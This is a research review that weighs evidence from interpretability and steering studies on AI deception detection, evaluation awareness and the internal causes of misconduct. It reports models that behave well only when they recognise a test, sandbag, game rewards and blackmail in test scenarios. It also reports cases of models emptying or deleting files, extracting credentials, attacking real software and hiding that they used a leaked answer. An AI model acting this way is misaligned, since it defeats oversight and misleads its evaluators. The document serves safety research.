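The claim passes the test of label dependence. Activations contain information that separates answers labeled as lies from those labeled as honest, and Dingeto's permutation tests support this for concealed knowledge. However, the labels are often based on an instruction or another model's judgment rather than a verified belief.

The signals that deception detectors pick up probably depend on training, but this has been only partly tested. The signal for sleeper agents was absent before their special training, and the signal for concealed knowledge disappeared when training removed the knowledge. Cooney and colleagues found that four kinds of detector worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models. None of these studies' main results includes a comparison with a model that has random weights, which would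 show how much a probe can detect from the words alone.

Most of the probes are not specific to deception. Probes built from unrelated questions did nearly as well as the sleeper-agent probe, fiction and truthful role-play set off the instruction-pair probe, and character-based directions mostly tracked the wording of a denial. The stress test's new probe and the two readouts of hidden knowledge did better on controls aimed at particular confounds. But the new probe detects when a model contradicts its default answers, and the readouts detect knowledge that the model holds, both of which are narrower than deception.

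Deception detectors fail most clearly on reliability in deployment. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help auditors decide where to look.

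## Judging experiments that suppress evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognizes the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can be stated in the model's output or remain internal. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness could undermine assessments that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 scenarios of a test. It might behave that way anywhere, or it might do so because it detects that it is being tested. To find out which, researchers subtract a steering vector that they believe represents "this is a test" and run the scenarios again. If misbehavior rises, they infer that some of the good behavior depended on recognizing the test.

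These experiments use a steering vector to suppress a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. They show how recognition affects misconduct only if the vector has no other effect on misconduct. A placebo vector can show how much a similar disturbance changes misconduct by itself, but only if the placebo doesn't affect recognition. If misconduct doesn't rise, researchers also need evidence that the steering vector weakened recognition.

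### Evidence that models recognize tests

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests. This supports the claim that the model's activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but benchmark questions and real requests differ in format, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format.

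Some experiments without steering also provide evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and its covert misbehavior increased. When they inserted such reasoning from another transcript, covert misbehavior decreased. Editing text has fewer hidden side effects than changing activations, but it can only test recognition that the model has put into words. A placebo edit would remove or insert an equally long piece of reasoning about something else.

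### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports a steering experiment on 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that seem to offer the model a chance to misbehave without getting caught. In one, a compliance scan is coming and the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. In over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said that it seemed to be in a test. It misbehaved in none of the 100, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

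Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts. For example, the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector contrasts an assistant being tested with an assistant talking to a user. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

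| Evaluation | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misconduct before steering | Misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the targeted ones. Steering against the random features reduced stated awareness less and produced no misconduct on the honeypots. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the idea that any strong enough disturbance makes the model misbehave.

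The control supports that conclusion, but comparing the worst targeted vector with the random ones would exaggerate the evidence. If the ten targeted features and the ten random ones were exchangeable, the most harmful of the 20 would be a targeted one half the time. A better comparison is the number of features in each group that caused any misconduct. If no random features did, the p-value would be 0.04 with four targeted features causing misconduct and 0.11 with three.

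The contrastive vectors had no matching control. Anthropic gave all the SAE features a standard length but multiplied the contrastive vectors by a constant, so their lengths still varied. Contrastive vectors made from unrelated sentences would have been a suitable placebo.

Anthropic also looked for a connection without steering the model. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four awareness-related features weakly predicted misconduct. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on steering, but differences between the scenarios could also produce a weak correlation.

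The experiment can't establish the model's true misconduct rate, though some readers concluded that steering had exposed one of about 8%. That figure is the highest among 14 vectors, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the output. In one example, the steered model deleted files without writing the reasoning it usually writes when it misbehaves, and Anthropic acknowledges that the vector may simply have impaired its reasoning. The true rate could also be higher than 8%, because a vector may only partly suppress the model's recognition that it is being evaluated.

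Even if the vectors do act on the model's recognition of tests, that doesn't show the model is scheming. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled honeypots, so what looks like recognition of a test may partly be recognition of scenarios where the model learned to refuse. In either case, the good behavior might not carry over to deployment, but broader training could fix that without a search for hidden goals.

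Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on evaluation awareness. It adds that the size of the effect varies greatly between datasets and that the steered model never behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and unspoken recognition

Anthropic used steering again for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 results came from automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke misconduct. According to the system card, as quoted in the online thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, steering against "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misconduct and reduced stated awareness. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

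If several vectors for the same concept have very different effects, the concept alone doesn't explain what the successful one does. "Testing vs. Conversation" might be the only vector that captures the model's recognition that it is being tested well, or it might also change something else, such as how strongly the model represents itself as talking to a person.

A drop in stated awareness doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognizing the test, because steering could only stop it from saying that it does. Anthropic therefore also used an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations in words. Ivanov's thread quotes Anthropic's finding that the unsteered Opus 4.6 had very high rates of unspoken awareness in a blackmail scenario.

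Oracles, like flexible alignment maps, can do the computation they are supposed to detect in the model. If the activations represent a fictional company and a convenient opportunity for blackmail, an oracle could infer that the scenario is a test even if the model had not. One useful control would be to run the oracle on activations from a model given the same scenario but never trained to behave differently in tests.

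### A model with a known habit

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it stopped recognizing tests, so the steering result can't be checked against a correct answer. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model that allows this check.

Researchers further trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on two sets of documents. One set described the model as using Python type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. The other described how the model recognizes an evaluation, including a cue that always indicates one. The researchers then trained the model to use type hints in evaluations. This gave it a harmless habit that depended on whether it seemed to be in a test.

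Next, they made a steering vector from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, using the model's activations from before this training, so it could not contain anything about the new habit. Steering with this vector made the trained model act as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present. In an informal follow-up, steering still had an effect when the response had to start with code, so steering does not work only by stopping the model from discussing the test first.

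This is a good positive control. It shows that a vector built from a general contrast between testing and deployment can reveal deployment behavior, even if its builders don't know what that behavior is. However, the training may have created an unusually simple link between the model's recognition of a test and its behavior. A frontier model may recognize tests from many cues, and its refusals have many other causes.

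The positive control also doesn't show that the steering is specific to evaluation awareness. Strong steering might suppress type hints for other reasons, for example by making the model write simpler code. To check this, researchers could train a second model to use type hints everywhere, since suppressing evaluation awareness shouldn't change how often that model uses them. They could also steer both models with vectors made from unrelated sentences.

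### A book on the top or bottom shelf

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested such vectors in 2026. Its Model Transparency Team replicated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights, using a scenario that gives the model a motive and an opportunity to blackmail someone. Smith's AI-generated news summary of the experiment, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, gives no blackmail rates or p-values, so the size of the effects remains uncertain.

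The team steered all layers at once and monitored the model's scores on mathematics and tool use to check that steering wasn't ruining its general ability. The targeted vectors contrasted evaluation with deployment. The placebo vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. In one pair, a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

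The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the main targeted vectors. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to none and to frequent statements that the scenario was a test. Other placebo vectors also had large effects, and a vector's effect did not always grow steadily with its strength.

These results weaken one of Anthropic's arguments about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic considered the possibility that its vectors mixed evaluation awareness with something about ethics. It thought this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behavior, but sentences about bookshelves don't mention it either.

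They also suggest that random SAE features may have been too easy a control for Anthropic's vectors, and that unrelated sentence pairs would have been a harder one. Generic damage probably doesn't explain the shelf vector's effect, because steering in opposite directions had opposite results.

### Is the effect unspecific, or was the placebo active?

The simplest reading is that the effect is not specific to the targeted vector. If a sentence about a bookshelf can produce as much blackmail as a sentence about an evaluation, then an increase in blackmail is poor evidence that the model behaved well because it recognized a test. The targeted vector may have weakened the model's recognition of the test, but the experiment would have given much the same result if it had not.

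On the other reading, the shelf vector also changed evaluation awareness, which violates the no-effect assumption. The results fit this reading well, because steering toward the top shelf increased statements about being in a test and eliminated blackmail. If the shelf vector weakens evaluation awareness as much as the targeted vector does, the two will produce equal amounts of blackmail even if they affect blackmail only through evaluation awareness.

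As with randomly reversed sentence pairs, a placebo made from shuffled labels can contain some of the treatment. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The researchers made a placebo vector from shuffled success and failure labels. It appeared to correct all the model's errors because it happened to point in the direction that makes the model answer "contradiction". Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length didn't change the answers.

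On the second reading, recognition could still affect blackmail, but the experiment doesn't reliably measure that effect. Stated awareness could also be a result of the decision not to blackmail. A model that refuses usually explains why, and "this appears to be a test" is a natural reason to give. A vector that acted only on the willingness to blackmail would then change both stated awareness and the blackmail rate in the observed directions.

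Economics offers one way to separate these possibilities. Economists call an intervention an instrument if it affects an outcome only through one cause. If every vector affects blackmail only through recognition, and the effects are roughly linear, the ratio of the change in blackmail to the change in recognition should be the same for every vector. Suppose the targeted vector lowers recognition by 40 percentage points and raises blackmail by 20 points. A shelf vector that lowers recognition by 20 points should then raise blackmail by 10 points. If it raises blackmail by 30 points, it must also affect blackmail in some other way.

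In the GLM-5 results, one vector made the model mention the test less often but also lowered the blackmail rate among responses that didn't mention it. The rate could have fallen just because steering changed which responses were in that group, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that less recognition of the test means more blackmail.

For example, suppose that 20 of 100 responses don't mention a test, and 10 of those 20 involve blackmail. After steering, 60 responses don't mention a test, and 15 of those 60 involve blackmail. Among responses that don't mention a test, the blackmail rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the number of blackmail responses has risen from 10 to 15. Researchers should therefore compare all responses, not only those that don't mention a test.

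The following experiments would provide better evidence:

- **Apply the shelf vector to Hua and colleagues' models.** If it suppresses type hints in the model that uses them only in tests, but not in one that uses them everywhere, it probably acts on recognition. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics.
- **Measure recognition separately.** A probe trained on other prompts could check whether the shelf vector changes recognition before the model starts to answer.
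- **Use many unrelated pairs.** Researchers could then rank the targeted vector among them instead of comparing it with a few.

According to Smith's summary, the AISI team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but calls for more work before anyone relies on them. That position is reasonable if it rests partly on other evidence, such as the experiments that edit a model's reasoning, because the shelf result alone gives no reason to prefer evaluation gaming as the explanation.

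### What the model believes about the test

"Recognizing a test" can also refer to several different beliefs. The AISI team tried vectors meant to change GLM-5's belief about the test's purpose, for example from testing safety to testing capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors meant to hide that it was a test.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* uses 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human reviewer. Steering toward the automated grader increased misconduct in scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage, and steering toward the human reduced it. Steering had little effect on blackmail. Both prompts in each pair describe the work being judged, so the results are hard to explain as simple suppression of evaluation awareness.

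Recognizing an evaluation can even make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people's software during a test at AISI. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Suppressing that belief might reduce misconduct. But the model also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the belief can't be the whole explanation.

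The direction of the effect therefore varies between models and scenarios. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering test awareness up or down had mixed effects on compliance with harmful requests. AISI found that Kimi K2.5, another open model, blackmailed about as often when it mentioned a test as when it did not. Researchers who test only for an increase in misconduct could miss a real decrease.

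If a model can detect steering, then steering meant to hide a test could itself become a cue that the model is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect whether researchers had added a vector to their activations, and the best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training. This doesn't show that models without this training notice steering.

### A null result on Llama

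A preregistered study by an independent researcher tested whether evaluation awareness causes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Llama 3.1 8B. It computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on deployment prompts from its average activations on evaluation prompts. Each question appeared in both benchmark and natural formats, and each format appeared with both evaluation and deployment framing, so format alone couldn't distinguish the two types of prompt.

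The direction detected new wordings of the framing with an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.64 for controls based on random directions, prompt length and format. At layer 24, the direction scored about 0.99 on the wordings used to make it but only 0.635 on new ones, so it had mostly picked up particular phrases. At layer 12, it scored 0.898 on new wordings, and the researcher chose that layer for the main steering test before seeing any steering results.

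To count as causal, steering had to change accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in the predicted direction and do better than 24 random directions at p < 0.05, among other conditions. Going from the strongest push toward "deployment" to the strongest push toward "evaluation" lowered accuracy by 1.77 points. A drop was predicted, but four of the 24 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.20). Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction, and random directions disturbed the model about as much.

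The result is weak evidence against a causal effect because the steering was so slight. Even the strongest steering changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.001, roughly equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to 52%. The researcher acknowledges this and plans to try stronger steering. The study used positive controls to check its software, and one caught a scoring error, but none tested whether steering at this strength could change sandbagging.

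The model also underperformed in response to its prompt, so its behavior may never have depended on recognizing a test. Adding the same vector to Hua and colleagues' model, at doses with a similar KL divergence, would show whether such a small intervention can change behavior that does depend on recognizing a test. Without that experiment, the Llama study shows mainly that a direction can detect a concept well yet have no visible effect on behavior at the doses tested.

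### The verdict on suppression experiments

The evidence is good for the weaker claims and poor for the ones on which a safety case would depend.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activations distinguish tests from deployment | Well supported | Detection survives new wordings and matched formats in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Steering reduces statements about being in a test | Well supported | All 14 vectors did so on Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, and by more than random features |
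| Steering can increase misconduct | Supported in some scenarios | It did so on honeypots but not on financial crimes |
| Misconduct increases because recognition falls | Plausible but unproven | A bookshelf vector did about as much on GLM-5 |
| The steered misconduct rate predicts the rate in deployment | Unsupported | The rate depends on the vector and on its strength |

The fourth claim matters most. Hua and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work, and the experiments that edited a model's reasoning provide some evidence that some models behave better when they recognize a test. But neither shows that this mechanism caused a particular steered model to misbehave. Anthropic cautiously describes Sonnet 4.5's good behavior as "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". That hypothesis is reasonable, but Anthropic's random-feature control is too weak to establish it.

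A steering experiment that finds no misconduct should carry little weight in a safety case unless the same vector, at the same strength, has revealed hidden behavior in a model known to act differently when tested. If steering does lead to new misconduct, that is a reason to investigate whatever the mechanism, because it identifies scenarios in which a modest internal change can make the model misbehave.

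Researchers could test the fifth claim with evaluations that models don't recognize. AISI has built a simulated coding deployment, and several models, including Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably tell its transcripts from real ones. If results from steering on an obvious test predicted misconduct rates in a setting like that, across several models, researchers would have a reason to trust steering where no realistic test exists.

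## Judging claims that an internal feature drives misconduct

To explain misconduct they have already seen, researchers look for a feature or direction that is active when a model misbehaves, name the state it seems to represent, and sometimes steer with it to see whether the misconduct changes. One of the most detailed attempts is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. The researchers studied early versions of the model, in which some kinds of misconduct were more common than in the final one. They used SAE features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and a tool that describes activations in words.

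### A feature labeled "guilt"

One training task required Mythos Preview to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this plan, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented ignoring the implied restriction as morally wrong.

The episode came from a monitoring system. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and distress, and added others they had noticed in individual transcripts. They flagged any transcript in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

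Flagging transcripts where a feature is unusually active is a sensible way to find ones worth reading, but it can't confirm what the feature means. If a team monitors 50 independent features, and each flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, together they will flag about 39% of those transcripts. If the team then keeps only the cases where a feature's label matches the misconduct, readers can't tell from the published examples how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong.

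If researchers chose a feature because it was active during misconduct, they need new data to test it. Suppose a team searches 10,000 features for any that were more active in each of five episodes of misconduct than in any of five ordinary episodes. An irrelevant feature has a 1/252 chance of passing, so about 40 will pass. On ten new episodes, all 40 would probably fail. Shuffling the labels of the original ten episodes would not replace the new data, because searching after nearly any shuffle would also find a feature that passes, and the p-value would be close to 1.

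Testing the feature on new data can rule out a chance correlation, but not confounds. The "guilt" feature might respond to emptying files, or to any improvised workaround, rather than to guilt. A good placebo population would be sessions in which the user asks the model to empty the files because it can't delete them. If the feature is just as active there, its label is wrong or at least too specific.

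In another episode from the card, researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. This change shows that those features were not simply active throughout the session. However, the model also wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the features may partly reflect its own words.

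### When strengthening a feature reduces the misconduct

If a feature drives misconduct, strengthening it should produce more. Anthropic tested this on a session in which the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout. Weakening it reduced attempts to extract credentials, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also reduced these attempts, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it.

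Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and its negative connotation. As evidence, the card reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and high in arousal, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But the highest cosine similarities were only 0.13. Emotion vectors also tend to resemble one another, so ten matches may be little more evidence than one. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.94 between "afraid" and "scared" in a small cybersecurity model.

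A generic disturbance might also reduce misconduct in both steering directions, since the researchers chose a session where the model had already misbehaved. Damage is a less likely explanation because the model refused in one direction and did ordinary work in the other. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would show how much of each reduction to expect from a generic disturbance.

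### Calm vectors and destructive actions

The card's main steering experiment studies destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic collected real coding sessions that contained such actions, cut each transcript just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there. The researchers then steered the model with many vectors, including emotion and persona vectors. An emotion vector comes from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel that emotion. A persona vector comes from contrasting the model's activations when it is prompted to act with different personalities.

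Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did persona vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". The card graphs these effects, but its text doesn't give the rates or the number of scenarios.

The graph compares steering toward each vector with steering away from it, which cancels any damage that both pushes cause equally. Its 95% confidence intervals cover variation between scenarios. They don't show how large an effect an unrelated vector would have, and the card describes no random or unrelated vectors for this experiment. Unrelated vectors were available, because the card's evaluation-awareness experiments used vectors built from sentence pairs about a train arriving at or leaving a station. Anthropic also selected the vectors with reliable effects from the panel, so their effects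 will look too large unless the researchers remeasured them on new scenarios.

The calm vectors also made the model less likely to stop and reason before acting, which could by itself increase destructive actions. Suppose the model takes the destructive step 40% of the time when it acts at once and 10% of the time when it reasons first. If a vector lowers the share of responses with reasoning from 50% to 30%, destructive actions rise from 25% to 31%, even if the vector has no other effect. A vector for short answers might have the same effect. Researchers could check for this by steering the model while making it reason every time. They could also count harmless actions as a placebo outcome, because a general tendency to act at once would increase those too.

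Anthropic found a matching pattern without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless responses in similar sessions. But in all the harmless responses, the model began to reason instead of acting at once, so the two groups differed in more than harm. Harmless actions would have been a better comparison.

### Desperation and reward hacking

In the card's section on model welfare, by contrast, Anthropic suggests that representations of negative emotion may contribute to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored. Anthropic tracked emotion vectors through long, failed tasks. In one, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed, then fell when it settled for a trivial special case. In another task, a tool returned no output over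 847 attempts, and "frustrated" peaked early while "desperate" built up gradually. In some cases these vectors rose before the model engaged in reward hacking.

These two transcripts are weak evidence for that claim. The model wrote "I'm stuck" in the first and "This is getting desperate" in the second, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters should respond to the text alone. A simple placebo is to have a model read the finished transcript as somebody else's work. If the curve looks the same, it isn't evidence about the state of the model that did the work. The curves are also averages over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and many things drift slowly over a long session. Researchers should therefore compare "desperate" with unrelated vectors on the same transcript.

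*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out a tension between the two parts of the card. Negative emotions, including frustration, seem to prevent destructive actions in one part and to precede reward hacking in the other. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different behaviors and only the first finding involves steering. But a company that made its model calmer to prevent reward hacking might cause more destructive actions.

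The emotion-vector method comes from a paper by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), which covers 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Peiris summarizes it, steering toward desperation increased reward hacking without visible desperation in the text. Steering away from calm also increased it, but the text was visibly agitated. This is better evidence than the two transcripts, because the researchers changed the activations and the behavior changed.

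Peiris argues that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. A model with no options left is in a situation that people describe as desperate, so a vector made from stories about desperation would pick up both the situation and the emotion. The card reports SAE features but no emotion vectors for the cover-ups, and emotion vectors but no SAE features for the failed tasks, so Peiris suggests applying both to the same episodes. If emotion vectors stay flat during a cover-up while concealment features are active, monitoring emotions would miss the cover-up.

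That result would matter for monitoring, but it wouldn't show what causes reward hacking. Peiris also proposes treating desperation as only a correlate if features for reward hacking become active before it or at the same time. This doesn't follow, because a cause can act through a later step. The situational account is as flexible as the emotional one, since a different situation can explain each new pattern. Peiris also writes that desperation steering left the behavior unchanged, which is the opposite of the finding described earlier in the same paper.

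Researchers could separate the two accounts more directly by writing stories about calm characters who have run out of options and desperate characters who still have several. They could then make one vector for desperation and another for having no options left. If only the second vector increases reward hacking, "desperation" is the wrong name for the cause.

Experiments on other models show why the name needs its own test:

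- *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that emotion vectors raised a model's predictions of the matching emotion and, on average, lowered the others. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length did not. This supports the claim that such vectors represent emotions, but not that they cause misconduct.
- Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the emotion directions from two small Qwen models and compared the damage with that from 50 random subspaces, matched for how much they changed the activations. On tweets, removing the emotion directions cost 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more accuracy at classifying sentiment. On film reviews the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither survived a multiple-comparison correction.
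- Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues steered their model toward "calm" and "desperate" on security exercises, using a placebo direction and ten repeated runs. Both vectors raised the score by about 2 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. If two nearly opposite labels have the same effect, neither label explains it.
- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the stress in the prompts for five models playing three puzzle games. Even prompts that described an existential threat barely changed how often the models cheated, while instructions not to cheat reduced it. This is only indirect evidence against the desperation claim, because nobody checked whether the prompts activated a desperation vector.

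### Persona vectors, emergent misalignment and refusal

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) made vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy. When training data shifted a model along a trait's vector, the model also tended to show that trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Correlations between the shift along one trait's vector and how strongly the model showed a different trait were 0.34 to 0.86. This is a demanding placebo because all the vectors were made in the same way. It shows that the vectors are partly specific to their traits, but also that a high correlation alone is weak evidence of specificity, since mismatched pairs reached 0.86.

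Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the same method to 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, making each vector from 200 examples. For misaligned traits such as deception and manipulation, steering scored 71.3 out of 100 for expressing the trait, compared with 69.4 for prompting. But across all behaviors, steering cut the relevance of the answers from about 80 to 44.0 and their coherence from about 88 to 49.3. Hallucination was one of the traits that steering increased most. Any vector that disrupts the model badly enough may make it hallucinate, as Raj's results suggested, so this trait especially needs a random-vector control.

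Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on something narrow, such as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features before and after such training and found a "toxic persona" feature. Steering with this feature could produce misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. Together, these effects are better evidence that the feature drives misalignment than its activity alone. But because the search covered many features, the chosen feature's effect should be measured on prompts that weren't used to select it.

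Refusal is a useful contrast because intervening on it has such large effects. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models. Removing one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers chose the direction using one set of prompts and tested it on others. Most general ability scores barely changed, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

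The side effects of Li and colleagues' unrelated vectors mostly tracked the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, which is further evidence. Generic damage is unlikely to produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that "refusal" describes everything the direction does.

| Work | Placebo treatment, or nearest equivalent | Placebo outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, destructive actions | Vectors for other emotions and traits | None described |
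| Chen and colleagues | Vectors for other traits | General knowledge |
| Bas and Novak | Prompting, not another vector | Coherence and relevance |
| Wang and colleagues | Other features that training had strengthened | Incoherent answers |
| Arditi and colleagues | The reverse intervention, on harmless requests | General ability and truthfulness |

### Descriptions of activations in words

The third tool in the card describes activations in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, and after training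 they recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This training doesn't require descriptions to be true. The verbalizer also first learns to summarize the text before each activation, so it can write something plausible from the topic alone. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the usual objection to such tools is that the verbalizer may rewrite the nearby text without revealing anything else about the activation.

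Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the verbalizer's descriptions against the text the model had read. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For example, the verbalizer named a particular source for a passage on Korean historical records, but the passage didn't mention that source. False claims usually had some connection to the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

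Anthropic relies on that last result when it treats a concept that recurs across tokens as solid evidence that the model represents it. But nearby activations share the same context, so the verbalizer can make the same mistake at each one. The checks also cover only claims about the text. Nobody can look up whether a model was thinking "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth", one of the card's descriptions of the leaked-answer episode.

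A placebo for these tools replaces the activation and keeps everything else the same:

- **Mismatched activations.** *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares each reconstruction with activations from other inputs to find the similarity expected by chance.
- **Swapped activations.** *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a different method that ranks possible concepts. It keeps the list of candidates fixed and swaps the activation, to see whether the ranking changes.
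- **The text without the activation.** *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asks the model directly about a hidden attribute, such as a writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. If the model can answer from the document, a correct description isn't evidence of knowledge that it can't or won't state.

Random vectors are a weak placebo here because the verbalizer may produce nonsense for anything unlike a real activation. For the leaked answer, a stronger placebo would be activations from a session in which the model widened a confidence interval for an honest reason. If the verbalizer still describes cheating, it is probably responding to the subject matter rather than to misconduct.

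Positive controls give mixed results. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the verbalizer's descriptions of their activations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer can't have copied the word from the text, where it never appears, but could have inferred it from the hints. Running the verbalizer on the original model's activations for the same hints would show how often that happens.

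Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a model with a hidden motive, and their verbalizer sometimes named the fictional study on which the model's training was based. They built the verbalizer from that same model, so this information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activations it was given. The right placebo would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary copy of the model.

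For evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions and treated this rate of about 4% as the noise floor. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from 0.5% to 14%, so the ten evaluations above 5% don't all clearly exceed it. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions missed the model's awareness even next to the words in which the model stated it. The measure did change as expected when the researchers steered the model or made prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but a state can do that without being a belief about being tested.

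Another way to test a description is to edit it. In one experiment, a prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. The model gave odd numbers more often with this vector than with a random one. An equally large edit to an unrelated part of the description would be a stricter placebo than a random vector.

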